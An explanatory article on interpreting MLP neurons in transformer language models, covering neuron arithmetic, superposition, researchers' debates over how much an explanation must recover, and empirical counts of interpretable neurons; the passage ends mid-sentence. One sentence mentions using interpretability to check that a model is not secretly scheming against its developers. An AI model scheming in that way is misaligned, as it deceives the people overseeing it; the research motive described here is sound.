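# Do interpretable inputs and outputs explain most neurons in transformer language models?

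## What does a neuron in a language model read and write?

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Through many layers of arithmetic, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. About two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters are in its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, also called feed-forward layers, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The units of these layers are called neurons.

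Researchers disagree about what it takes to explain a neuron. Some think it is enough to know which input text activates the neuron and which output tokens it makes more likely. Others think most neurons compute intermediate quantities that can't be described in terms of input text or output tokens. Both sides agree on the arithmetic a neuron performs, and much of their dispute depends on the details of that arithmetic.

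### From a token to a prediction

Take the text "The capital of Ireland is". The model starts by looking up a vector for each token in a table called the embedding matrix. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI that interpretability researchers still use, each vector has 768 numbers and the table has 50,257 rows, one per token. The vector for "is" then becomes the start of a running total at its position in the text. Each layer adds a vector to that total. This running total is the residual stream, and Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write it as

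r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i),

where r(0) is the embedding, a(i) is what the attention part of layer i adds and m(i) is what the MLP part adds.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention head computes weights over the current token and all earlier ones, applies a linear transformation to the residual streams at those positions, and adds the weighted sum to the current stream. For example, a head at "is" that puts most of its weight on "Ireland" can bring information about Ireland to the position where the model uses it. The MLP comes next and works on one position at a time, so its neurons depend on earlier tokens only through what attention has already brought over.

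After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The matrix holds one vector per token, and the token's logit is the dot product of that vector with the final residual stream. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a logit is meaningful only relative to the others.

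Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, in which the embedding goes straight to the unembedding. Such a model can at best learn which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Every larger transformer also contains this direct path, but anything else in its prediction that depends on the text has to pass through attention heads and neurons.

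This account and the calculations below leave out normalisation. Modern transformers normalise the residual stream, roughly by rescaling it to a standard length, before each attention and MLP part reads it and again before the unembedding.

### The arithmetic of one neuron

An MLP layer is a row of neurons working side by side. In GPT-2, as Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, set out, each neuron has a reading vector w, a bias b and an output vector v. If x is the residual stream at some position, then

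activation: n = σ(w · x + b)

contribution to the residual stream: n × v

The dot product w · x is large when x points the same way as w. The function σ is nonlinear. Its simplest form, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero; GPT-2 uses a smooth variant called GELU. A neuron "reads" only in the sense that it reduces 768 numbers to one, and "writes" only in the sense that it adds a fixed direction scaled by that number. The layer's output is the sum of all its neurons' contributions, plus a constant vector in models that have one.

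Most newer open models use a different neuron. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried several designs in which each neuron has two reading vectors, and the one that caught on is SwiGLU:

activation: n = Swish(g · x) × (w · x)

Here g is the gate vector, w is the linear reading vector, and v is the output vector as before. Swish(z) is z multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with z. It is close to z when z is large and positive, close to zero when z is large and negative, and dips slightly below zero in between. A third set of weights adds parameters, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons per layer by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, to keep the comparison fair. The gated version still predicted held-out text better, with a log-perplexity (lower is better) of 1.636 against 1.677 for ReLU. Shazeer offered no explanation and attributed the improvement to "divine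 benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use SwiGLU, and calls the theoretical reasons for its success poorly understood.

The gate lets a neuron be strongly active in two ways, with a positive or a negative activation. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe a hypothetical neuron whose gate vector stands for "a verb comes next" and whose linear reading vector stands for the word "review". When a verb is due, the neuron adds its output vector if the stream points towards "review" (a positive activation) and subtracts it if the stream points away (a negative activation). Someone who collects only the texts with the highest positive activations will miss the texts where the neuron subtracts its output vector.

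### Direct and indirect effects

Suppose the residual stream had only four dimensions and held (2, 1, 0, 0) at the word "is". An ordinary neuron with ReLU has the reading vector (1, 0, 0, 0) and a bias of −1. The dot product of its reading vector with the stream is 2, and adding the bias gives 1. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so the activation is 1.

If the neuron's output vector is (0, 0, 3, 0), the stream becomes (2, 1, 3, 0). If the unembedding vector for "Dublin" is (0, 0, 1, 0), that token's logit rises from 0 to 3. Someone looking only at the output could easily describe this neuron as one that promotes "Dublin".

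Suppose instead that the neuron's output vector is (0, 0, 0, 3) and that no token's unembedding vector uses the fourth coordinate. The stream becomes (2, 1, 0, 3), and no logit changes. But suppose a neuron in a later layer has the reading vector (0, 0, 0, 1), no bias, and the output vector (0, 0, 1, 0). The stream's fourth coordinate is 3, so this neuron's activation is 3, and it adds (0, 0, 3, 0) to the stream. This again raises the logit for "Dublin" by 3.

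The first neuron's *direct effect* on a logit is the change it makes through the residual stream alone, with no later component responding to it. For an activation n, an output vector v and a token with unembedding vector u, the direct effect is n × (v · u). It is 3 in the first version of the example and 0 in the second. The *indirect effect* is the change that occurs because later attention heads and neurons read what the neuron wrote. It is 0 in the first version and 3 in the second. A neuron in the last MLP layer has only a direct effect, because no attention heads or neurons come after it. In earlier layers, a neuron's direct effect can differ from its total effect.

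Indirect effects are also harder to determine because they depend on the rest of the model. If the later neuron has a bias of −2, the indirect effect drops to 1, and with a bias of −3 it disappears, even though the first neuron has not changed.

In a real model, the unembedding vectors probably have at least a small component in almost every direction, so a neuron that writes to a direction tokens barely use should have a small direct effect on the output rather than none. Still, Elhage and colleagues found that in models with a wide residual stream, the embedding and unembedding vectors concentrate in a fairly small fraction of the dimensions. Layers can use the many remaining dimensions to pass each other information that has little to do with any particular token. The analysis does not settle how many neurons use those dimensions.

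To measure a neuron's total effect, direct and indirect together, researchers usually use *ablation*. They replace the neuron's activation with another value, run the rest of the model, and see what changes. The replacement can be zero, the neuron's average activation over many texts, or its activation on a different text. The measured effect depends on which they choose. If the neuron in the example has an average activation of 0.5, setting it to zero lowers the "Dublin" logit by 3, while setting it to its average lowers the logit by only 1.5. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) warns that zeros can push a model into states it never reaches on real text, which makes the result hard to trust.

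They also warn that the later parts of a model sometimes compensate for the damage. For example, suppose the neuron that writes (0, 0, 3, 0) is followed by a neuron with the reading vector (0, 0, −1, 0), a bias of 3 and the output vector (0, 0, 1, 0). While the first neuron is active, the later one computes −3 + 3 = 0. If the first neuron is ablated, the later one's activation rises to 3, which restores the logit. The first neuron therefore has a direct effect of 3, an indirect effect of −3 and a total effect of zero. Someone who only ran the ablation would conclude that the neuron is useless, even though its output vector suggests that it is a "Dublin" neuron.

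### Looking at a vector through the vocabulary

*Vocabulary projection* is the standard shortcut for finding out what a neuron writes. It multiplies the neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix, which gives one number per vocabulary token, and picks out the tokens with the highest and lowest numbers. Apart from normalisation, each number is the neuron's direct effect on that token's logit per unit of activation. The method needs no text and very little computing. It measures only direct effects, so in the example it returns "Dublin" for the output vector (0, 0, 3, 0) but a row of zeros for (0, 0, 0, 3). Applied to the whole residual stream partway through the model, the same multiplication is called the *logit lens*, and it gives the prediction the model would make if it skipped its remaining layers. Ferrando and colleagues note that the logit lens gives implausible predictions in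 some models, so researchers have trained small correcting functions to apply before the multiplication.

Similarly, multiplying a neuron's reading vector by the embedding matrix shows how strongly each token at the neuron's own position raises or lowers the neuron's input. In a one-layer model, this product and the corresponding products for each attention head cover everything the neuron reads. In a deeper model, the neuron also reads what neurons in earlier layers wrote. Those contributions are nonlinear in the tokens, so no single table of per-token effects can capture them.

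### Why neurons, and how many there are

The residual stream of GPT-2 small is a list of 768 numbers, but researchers don't try to explain these one by one because the individual coordinates are arbitrary. Attention heads and neurons read from the stream and write to it through linear maps, so one could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and get a model that behaves identically even though every coordinate holds a different number.

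Rotating the neurons' values before applying σ and rotating them back afterward can change the result, because σ acts on each value separately. For example, suppose two neurons have values 1 and −1 before ReLU. Applying ReLU directly gives (1, 0). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Interpretability researchers say that the neurons form a privileged basis, because σ treats their axes differently from other directions. This may encourage meaningful properties to line up with individual neurons during training, but it doesn't guarantee that any given neuron is interpretable.

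The contrast is a little less clear in practice, because individual residual coordinates are also special in trained models, as Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) report in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales its updates coordinate by coordinate. But neurons still have a clear measured advantage. Arora and colleagues looked for small sets of units in Llama 3.1 8B that suffice for making a verb agree with its subject. The sets of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than the sets of coordinates of the MLP layer's output.

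Even so, there are many neurons to explain. In the table below, the first row uses the dimensions that Gurnee and colleagues list, the Llama rows come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and the last row comes from *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026). The last two columns are calculated from these figures.

| Model | Layers | Width of residual stream | Neurons per layer | Neurons in total | Neurons per residual dimension |
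|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 768 | 3,072 | 36,864 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 4,096 | 14,336 | 458,752 | 112 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,384 | 53,248 | 6,709,248 | about 410 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 2,048 | 98,304 | 4,718,592 | 2,304 |

Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has 128 small MLPs with 768 neurons each, and only 8 of these MLPs run for any given token, so each token uses about 295,000 of the model's 4.7 million neurons. Most published work on individual neurons concerns models like those in the first two rows.

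### Polysemanticity and superposition

A neuron is *polysemantic* if it activates for several unrelated things. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of neurons in image models that respond to both poetry and dice. Ferrando and colleagues write that researchers have found neurons with a single clear meaning, but that most neurons respond to inputs with no apparent connection. This is a problem for describing neurons by the text that activates them, because a list of unrelated triggers may be accurate without explaining much. The triggers may also have something in common that the reader of the list has missed.

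*Superposition* is a hypothesis about why this happens. Interpretability researchers use the word *feature* for a direction in a model's activations that stands for one property, such as "this text is in French". A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but a model can fit in more features by letting their directions overlap a little. For example, three features can lie in a plane 120 degrees apart, so that each has a dot product of −0.5 with the other two. When only the first feature is present, reading along its direction gives 1 and reading along either of the others gives −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0. Two dimensions can therefore represent three features without error if only one is present at a time. If the first two are present together, though, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1, so the scheme works well only when features rarely occur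 together. This fits with experiments on toy models, described by Ferrando and colleagues, in which superposition appeared once the features were made rare in the training data.

Superposition among neurons implies polysemanticity, because if a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature. Polysemanticity can also occur without superposition. For example, a layer with two neurons and two features could store each feature as a mixture of both neurons. Both neurons would then look polysemantic, even though the layer has as many neurons as features and a rotation would separate the features.

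## What does each side claim, and what would count as explaining most neurons?

Suppose a model receives the text "The capital of the country where Guinness was first brewed is" and predicts "Dublin". A neuron in a middle layer is strongly active at "is". It is also active in texts about Cork, James Joyce and the Irish parliament, so a researcher labels it "Ireland". Whether this label explains the neuron depends on which of three claims the researcher is making.

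### Three claims about the same neuron

The weakest claim, the *readability claim*, is that most neurons have an input condition and an effect that a person can put into words, using whatever concepts the model works with at that depth. The Ireland neuron would fit this claim if it were active when the country in question is Ireland and added a direction that later neurons use to look up facts about Ireland, even though this description mentions no output token.

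The *endpoint claim* is stronger. It requires that a person can state the condition in terms of input text and the effect in terms of output tokens. The neuron would fit this claim if the description "active on texts about Ireland, makes 'Dublin' and 'Irish' more likely" left out nothing important.

The *black-box claim* is that once the inputs and outputs are interpretable, the neurons between them are only connections and need no explanation of their own.

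| Claim | What someone on the internal-processing side would answer |
|---|---|
| Readability claim | Many neurons respond to mixtures of things, or compute quantities for which people have no concept. |
| Endpoint claim | Many neurons have a readable condition and effect, but only in terms of intermediate quantities that neither the text nor the output tokens describe. |
| Black-box claim | The way neurons combine decides what the model does on new inputs, so an account that skips them leaves the behaviour unexplained. |

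The endpoint claim implies the readability claim, but not vice versa. A clearly readable neuron in the middle of a model can be evidence against the endpoint claim if it computes an intermediate quantity. The black-box claim is separate from both, since someone could consistently believe that the middle neurons are unreadable and not worth reading.

Few researchers, if any, explicitly defend the endpoint claim or the black-box claim. Both are closer to working assumptions, which researchers make when they label neurons with example texts and promoted tokens and then stop. A narrower black-box claim, such as one that covers only the lookup of stored facts, would be easier to defend. *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023) tried to reverse-engineer this lookup at the level of neurons.

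Anthropic (2023) disputes the readability claim, concluding that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding because so many neurons are polysemantic. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a post on the Alignment Forum, raises a more basic objection, that a model could work entirely by manipulating elementary variables and many of those variables could still correspond to no concept that people find interpretable. This objection would apply even if someone separated every polysemantic neuron into its parts.

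The endpoint claim also has a version that is true but useless. A neuron's activation is a fixed function of the model's input, so in principle one could describe any neuron by listing its activation on every possible text. But GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10^47 texts of ten tokens. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, treats this as the basic problem of the field in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022). The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length, so nobody can understand a model by going through them. He thinks considering only realistic inputs helps less than one might hope, because they still vary in a great many ways. An endpoint description therefore has to be short to count as an explanation.

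How short a description can be depends on what it may mention. "Active on the token 'Dublin'" is plainly about the input text. "Active when the country that the sentence indirectly refers to is Ireland" is also about the text in a sense, since a well-informed reader could check it, but the reader would have to work out some of what the model computes. If the endpoint claim allows any property that a reader could work out, its input half becomes almost the same as the readability claim. The two are distinct only if the descriptions stay fairly close to the words in the text.

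### The argument from depth

In Llama 3.1 8B, only neurons in the first layer read a residual stream that no other neuron has written to, and only neurons in the last layer write to a stream that no other neuron will read. These 2 layers out of 32 contain 6.25% of the neurons, and none of those neurons is next to both endpoints. In the 126-layer Llama 3.1 405B, the share is 1.6%. These small shares seem to refute the endpoint claim, but they don't by themselves show that all the remaining neurons work on intermediate quantities.

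The conclusion doesn't follow, because layers add to the residual stream and don't replace it. Leaving out normalisation and the bias, the input to a neuron in layer i with reading vector w is

w · r(0) + w · [a(1) + m(1) + … + a(i−1) + m(i−1)] + w · a(i).

The first term comes directly from the token embedding, however deep the neuron is, and every neuron can directly affect the logits. A neuron in layer 16 could therefore detect one token and promote another without help from other neurons. The count measures how many neurons are next to an endpoint, not how many interact directly with one.

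The direct paths don't establish the endpoint claim either. For a neuron in layer 20, the embedding is one term in a sum that also contains 20 attention outputs and 19 MLP outputs. Any of these may be larger than the embedding, and earlier layers can cancel the embedding by writing its negative. A neuron in the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B also has a direct path to the logits, but 444,416 neurons in later layers read from the stream it writes to. Settling the question requires measuring how much of a neuron's input comes from each source and how much of its effect is direct.

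In a one-layer transformer, the endpoint claim holds almost by construction, because there are no earlier or later neurons to include in an account. The account may still be unreadable, because a neuron's effects on the whole vocabulary need not form any pattern, and attention weights depend on combinations of tokens. Olah describes a related case: in a transformer with attention heads but no MLP layers, researchers can use linearity to describe every operation in terms of the model's inputs and outputs. He compares this to describing a function in a computer program by its arguments and return value alone, and adds that in most cases this isn't possible. Findings about neurons in one-layer models are therefore poor evidence about neurons in deeper ones.

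### Labels, activations and loss

In the weakest sense, explaining a neuron means giving it a label. One could then report the share of neurons with labels, but a label can be easy to write and still fail to describe what the neuron does.

Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues argued about a case of this kind in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (December 2023). Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a model from its components. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, were sceptical about it, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was more hopeful. Nanda mentioned a neuron that activates on French text as a sign that models have a structure people can understand. Shlegeris answered that the neuron might do something inexplicable, but only when the text is in French.

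Greenblatt argued that a model may have many neurons that look roughly like French neurons, and that they can't all be doing the same thing. Each probably does something more specific, and much of its usefulness to the model may lie in the difference between what the label predicts and what the neuron does. Nanda agreed that the neuron probably had a more nuanced role. He and his colleagues had studied it only on EuroParl, the proceedings of the European Parliament, and had found several French neurons, some of which mattered far more than others. He had offered the neuron only as evidence that the model had more structure than a random one would.

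A more demanding standard is to predict the neuron's activation on new texts from its label. One can score the predictions by the share of the variance they account for:

1 − (mean squared error of the predictions) / (variance of the activation).

This score can be high even if Greenblatt's worry is justified. Suppose 10% of tokens are in French, and a neuron's activation is 4 on half of these, 6 on the other half and 0 on all other tokens. Using the label "French", we would predict 5 on French tokens and 0 elsewhere. The mean squared error is 0.1 and the variance is 2.35, so the label accounts for about 96% of the variance. But if later neurons use the difference between 4 and 6 to choose between "le" and "la", the label doesn't help us predict which one they choose.

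A third standard would catch this. It replaces the neuron's activation with the predicted one, runs the rest of the model, and checks how well the model still predicts text. The usual measure is the *loss*, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Lower is better. The share of loss recovered is

(loss with the neuron ablated − loss with the prediction put in) / (loss with the neuron ablated − original loss).

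If the original loss is 3.00, ablation raises it to 3.10, and the predicted activation brings it down to 3.04, the explanation recovers 60%.

Even this tests only the input half of the endpoint claim. The model multiplies the predicted activation by the neuron's real output vector, and the later layers respond to the result as usual. A good score therefore shows that someone has described when the neuron is active, but they haven't had to explain what the later layers do with its output. To test the output half, one could keep the neuron's direct effect on the logits, stop later components from responding to the neuron, and measure how much of the loss is still recovered.

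The word "most" is ambiguous too. In Llama 3.1 8B a bare majority is 229,377 neurons, but a majority of neurons may account for only a small part of what the model does. In an early experiment, Google DeepMind (2018) deleted neurons from networks, including some that responded selectively to one kind of image, such as pictures of cats. The researchers found little relationship between how selective a neuron was and how much the network depended on it. These were not language models, so the finding may not carry over. Still, we can't assume that the half of a language model's neurons that are easiest to label account for half of its behaviour.

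### How much of the loss is enough?

How much a description explains depends heavily on the measure. The well-known description of induction heads, a type of attention head, is that they find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it. In the 2023 dialogue, Shlegeris guessed that this might be less than 1% of an explanation. Nanda thought 1% was far too low and proposed replacing the head with a program that does exactly what the description says, then comparing the result with replacing the head's output by its average. Shlegeris then guessed 10–20%, at least ten times his first figure, and Greenblatt thought the new guess fitted Redwood's experimental results.

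Nanda's best example of a successful explanation was an attention head in GPT-2 small that suppresses tokens the model would otherwise copy from earlier in the text. This description recovered 77% of the loss, and a more specific version recovered 30–40%. Shlegeris objected that 30–40% is not a complete explanation, and that explanations might need "many nines of reliability".

Greenblatt argued that an explanation should recover about 99% of a model's performance, because simple models already achieve most of the possible improvement in predicting ordinary text. Suppose, with invented figures, that a table of token frequencies has a loss of 6.0, an older model has a loss of 2.1 and a newer one has a loss of 2.0. The newer model improves on the table by 4.0 and the older model by 3.9, which is 97.5% as much. An explanation that recovers only 95% of the newer model's improvement therefore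 predicts text worse than the older model does, and it may have missed everything that makes the newer model more capable. By Greenblatt's rough calculation, an explanation of GPT-4 that recovered less than about 98% would perform no better than GPT-4's predecessor, GPT-3.5.

Nanda found this compelling but didn't accept the conclusion. He argued that the important differences between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 come from a few crucial places where only GPT-4 is right, not from GPT-4 being 1% better everywhere. If so, one could explain those places without explaining 99% of everything. He also expected models to be large stacks of "boring heuristics" that interact in messy ways, which would make 99% very hard to reach. And some of the missing loss might come from the test itself, since inserting artificial activations can disturb the rest of the model. Shlegeris saw no reason to blame the test when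 the explanation might be wrong. Greenblatt suggested retraining the rest of the model around the explanation, which might remove some of the disturbance.

The commenters on the dialogue disagreed about what the missing loss means. Rohin Shah wrote that existing methods for finding circuits reach 99% only by including a large fraction of the model. He guessed that models themselves are messy at that level of detail, so better methods wouldn't remove the problem. John Wentworth expected the opposite and considered current methods primitive. By July 2025, according to an interview with Rob Wiblin, Nanda had moved from hoping that researchers would fully reverse-engineer models to seeing interpretability as one useful tool among many.

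Greenblatt wanted 99% mainly for safety purposes, such as checking that a model isn't secretly scheming against its developers. A claim about *most* neurons doesn't need such a high standard. But his point about easy predictions matters especially for the endpoint claim, because a table of which token tends to follow which is already a description in terms of inputs and outputs. Endpoint descriptions could recover much of the loss by capturing the same patterns as the table. Measuring how much they improve on the table's predictions, especially on text that it predicts badly, would be more informative.

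### A model that draws animals

An accurate description of when something is active can still name the wrong variable. In a comment on the 2023 dialogue, Lucius Bushnaq illustrates this with an imaginary model that draws any animal a user asks for. Its first thirty layers turn the request into fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length. The next thirty layers draw the picture from these numbers alone, without using the concept of a giraffe.

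Now someone examines the second half with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Bushnaq expects items such as "giraffe" and "elephant", and with a larger dictionary "fat giraffe". Each would correlate well with the requests. But if someone set the fifty numbers to fit a unicorn, the model would draw one, even if its training data contained no unicorns. Someone who knew the fifty attributes could easily predict this, but someone who had only the list of animals could not.

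Bushnaq aimed the example at sparse autoencoders, but it also applies to labelling neurons by their inputs. Suppose a neuron in the second half is active when the tail is long and the body is large. A researcher who collected the requests that activate it might label it with a list of animals. That label could predict the neuron's activation well on every animal in the collection but fail on the unicorn. Labelling the neuron by its output would work no better, because one neuron's contribution to a drawing need not resemble any animal. This neuron would satisfy the readability claim but not the endpoint claim.

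The commenter nostalgebraist replied that the animal-drawing model does one thing on every input, while a language model can do a huge number of things but does roughly one at a time. A separate set of attributes for every task would need far more numbers than the model has room for. It would also be wasteful, because most combinations would be nonsense, such as an animal's height together with the mood of a Latin verb. So the model reuses the same dimensions for different purposes in different contexts. The attributes within a task may all be in use at once, but each task is rare. A sparse autoencoder with a limited dictionary might then find the fifty attributes after all, because using a thousand entries for animals would leave too few for other tasks.

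This is a good defence of sparse autoencoders, but it doesn't support the endpoint claim much. Even if the model uses these attributes within each task, they are still intermediate quantities. If the model reuses its dimensions across tasks, a neuron may contribute to tail length in one context and to something unrelated in another. Its list of activating texts would then mix several tasks.

Another commenter, Sam Marks, reported an experiment on whether such descriptions reflect what a model has learned or only patterns in the text. He and his colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the MLP layers of Pythia-70m, a small language model, and on the same model with random weights. The random model's dictionaries looked much worse. Most of their units had no obvious pattern, and the most interesting ones responded to particular tokens. The difference suggests that training creates some of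 the structure the autoencoders find. But units that respond to a single token appeared even without training, so a label that names one input token is weak evidence that a unit does anything useful.

### Are the neurons variables of a program?

Some writers on interpretability doubt that the network contains the concepts at all. They think concepts belong to the world and to the data that describe it. What a central bank is, for example, depends on relations between governments, banks and borrowers. Text contains scattered information about these relations, and training on it changes the weights, but those changes need not be concentrated in one place. If they are right, it would make more sense to study the data and how they shape the model than to study neurons.

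One reply is that information spread over many neurons can still be found by looking along directions other than those of individual neurons. A second reply is that training has a reason to concentrate such information in the activations, even if it has no reason to concentrate it in the weights. Many later computations depend on whether a text is about a central bank, and a single signal that they can all use is more efficient than many incomplete copies. Neither reply shows that a model has a full understanding of central banks, but explaining how it predicts the next token doesn't require one.

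Olah takes nearly the opposite view to the sceptics. He compares a model's parameters to a compiled program, its activations to the program's memory, and its neurons or feature directions to variables. A parameter describes how one activation affects a later one, so nobody can understand it without understanding both activations, just as nobody can understand the instruction y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for. Olah therefore says that finding and understanding interpretable neurons is arguably "the central task" of mechanistic interpretability.

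If the comparison is right, the black-box claim is wrong for most purposes. A program that looks up its answers in a table and one that calculates them can agree on every input anyone has tried, then differ on the next. One has to look inside them to know which is which. Olah also writes that a variable ultimately gets its meaning from how the rest of the program uses it. To explain a neuron, one would then need to know which later components use its output and how, in addition to its output vector and the texts that activate it. Olah doesn't assume that each neuron is one variable, however. Many neurons are polysemantic, and he expects this to make reverse-engineering much harder, as it is for programs that store their variables in strange places.

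The comparison does allow for limited black boxes. Programmers often use a function without reading its code, because they know what its arguments and return value mean. Wentworth's comment on the 2023 dialogue suggests when this would be reasonable in a neural network. He recommends looking for a small set of variables that almost completely determines some other part of the system. Anyone who finds such a set can ignore everything else that might have influenced that part, even before they know the mechanism. In a deep model, though, the variables at the boundary of such a part will often be intermediate quantities themselves, so one could skip the neurons inside the part but would still have to interpret what enters and leaves it.

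## How many neurons can be described by the text that activates them?

Interpretable inputs are easier to test for than interpretable outputs. Anyone with access to a model can run it over a lot of text, record where a neuron is active, and look for what those places have in common. Published estimates of how often this works range from well under 1% of neurons to more than half, mostly because researchers differed in what they counted as a description.

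### One or two minutes per neuron

In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) had human raters judge whether neurons were interpretable. For each neuron, a rater looked at about 20 passages containing the tokens on which it was most active, and had one or two minutes to decide whether a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. The rule could be as narrow as the word "apple" or as broad as any phrase about music. In ordinary transformers with 1 to 64 layers, the raters marked about 35% of neurons as interpretable.

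The team mainly wanted to test a new activation function, SoLU, which multiplies a layer's vector of values by its own softmax, so that large values suppress small ones. SoLU turns (4, 1, 4, 1) into roughly (2, 0, 2, 0), leaves (4, 0, 0, 0) almost unchanged, and shrinks (1, 1, 1, 1) to a quarter of its size. A feature spread thinly over many neurons loses most of its strength, so training should favor giving features their own neurons. In SoLU models with up to 40 layers, the raters marked about 60% of neurons.

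These percentages come from small samples. The raters saw 60 neurons from each model, so the 35% has a sampling error of about five percentage points. At 64 layers they accepted 42% of SoLU neurons and 33% of ordinary ones, which is 25 neurons against 20, and chance could easily produce that gap. The raters differed from each other by more than that. One accepted only about 20% of ordinary neurons, while the other two accepted about 40%.

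The 60% may also overstate how interpretable SoLU makes a model. Models that used SoLU alone performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller. An extra normalisation step restored the lost performance, but Elhage and colleagues suspect that it did so partly by letting the model carry other features in small activations, which the raters never saw. Neither percentage covers the gated neurons used in most newer open models.

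### Neurons that join words and neurons that spell them

The team also formed a rough picture of what neurons do at different depths by browsing neurons in the SoLU models rather than counting them. They describe this picture as preliminary.

Many early neurons join tokens into words. One is active on "ing" when the previous token is "Trend", so later layers can treat "Trending" as one word. Other early neurons separate different uses of the same token. One is active on "die" in German, another in Dutch and a third in Afrikaans, and none is active on the English word. Some neurons in the middle layers are more abstract, such as one that is active on a number only when the number is a count of people.

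Some late neurons help the model complete words that are split into several tokens. One in the last layer is active on the token "st" and makes "rag" more likely, as in "stragglers". Another is active on "n" and makes "app" more likely, as in "nappies".

The early examples fit the input half of the endpoint claim well, since a short statement about nearby tokens describes when each neuron is active. The people-counting neuron fits less well, because checking its description requires understanding the sentence. For the spelling neurons, "active on 'st'" is probably an incomplete description, even though they appear to be the simplest, with one token in and one token out. Elhage and colleagues think the model already represents the whole word internally and the neuron converts it back into tokens. If so, the neuron's activation also depends on the model's choice of word, which isn't in the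 text yet.

### Starting from a property

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) started with a property of text, such as being Python code, and looked for neurons that detect it. Their method, sparse probing, trains a simple classifier to recognise the property from the activations of only k neurons in a layer. With k = 1, it finds the single neuron that best indicates the property. They tried more than 100 properties on seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

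In the early layers, Gurnee and colleagues found that identifying a phrase such as "social security" usually takes a combination of neurons, because each neuron also responds to many unrelated phrases. Statistics of the weights suggested that superposition is much more common in the first quarter of the layers than later on. This fits the experience of the SoLU team, who had made almost no progress in interpreting early neurons in ordinary models. Early neurons may join words in both SoLU and ordinary models, with each neuron in the ordinary ones handling several words. In the middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed dedicated to a single property of the context, such as the programming language. The French neuron that Nanda and Greenblatt argued about is one of these context neurons.

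Sparse probing can't measure what share of neurons can be described, because it tests only for properties that researchers choose in advance. Its results also depend on the examples used for contrast. If a dataset contrasts politicians' names with random words, a neuron that responds to any person's name will look like a politician neuron. If it contrasts them only with other people's names, a neuron that responds to politics in general will also look like one. For reasons like these, the team wrote that they couldn't conclusively show that any neuron was monosemantic, meaning that it responds to just one thing.

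### Dead, token-detecting and positional neurons

*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2024) counts neuron activations in Meta's OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. These models use ReLU, which often makes a neuron's activation exactly zero, so activations can be counted without choosing a minimum strength.

In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons were never active on over 20 million tokens of varied text. Almost all of these "dead" neurons are in the first half of the network, and larger models have more of them. Some may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample. The share of neurons that can be described depends heavily on whether dead neurons are counted. If 70% of a layer is dead and an observer can describe half of the rest, that is 15% of the whole layer or 50% of its active neurons.

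The team also looked for token detectors. A neuron qualified if it was active at least 95% of the time that one of its trigger tokens appeared, and if those tokens, usually variants of one word, accounted for at least 95% of its activations. This test is much stricter than the one the SoLU raters used, because it covers every activation and not only the strongest. The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 token detectors, roughly 0.2% of its about 2.4 million neurons (64 layers of 36,864), but together they detect more than 10,000 different tokens.

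Voita and colleagues suggest that text contains a limited number of simple patterns, so a model with more neurons can dedicate some of them to single patterns. This could explain why they found so many dedicated neurons in early layers, while Gurnee's team, working with much smaller models, mostly found shared ones. The two sets of models also have different activation functions, so size may not be the only reason.

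Other neurons depend on a token's position. In the second layer of the smallest OPT model, ten neurons are each active in regular bands of positions, and together the bands cover the whole length of the input. The texts that activate one of these neurons would appear to have nothing in common, even though the neuron has a simple description in terms of the input. This banded pattern is common in the smaller OPT models and absent from the largest.

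The 350-million-parameter model in the family has no dead neurons, and far fewer of its neurons respond to only a handful of tokens. Unlike the others, it normalises after each attention and MLP part instead of before. If such a small design choice can change the counts this much, percentages from one family of models are a poor guide to those in another.

### Asking a language model to describe the neurons

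Human raters can't get through hundreds of thousands of neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave the job to OpenAI's GPT-4. Most later work follows the same steps:

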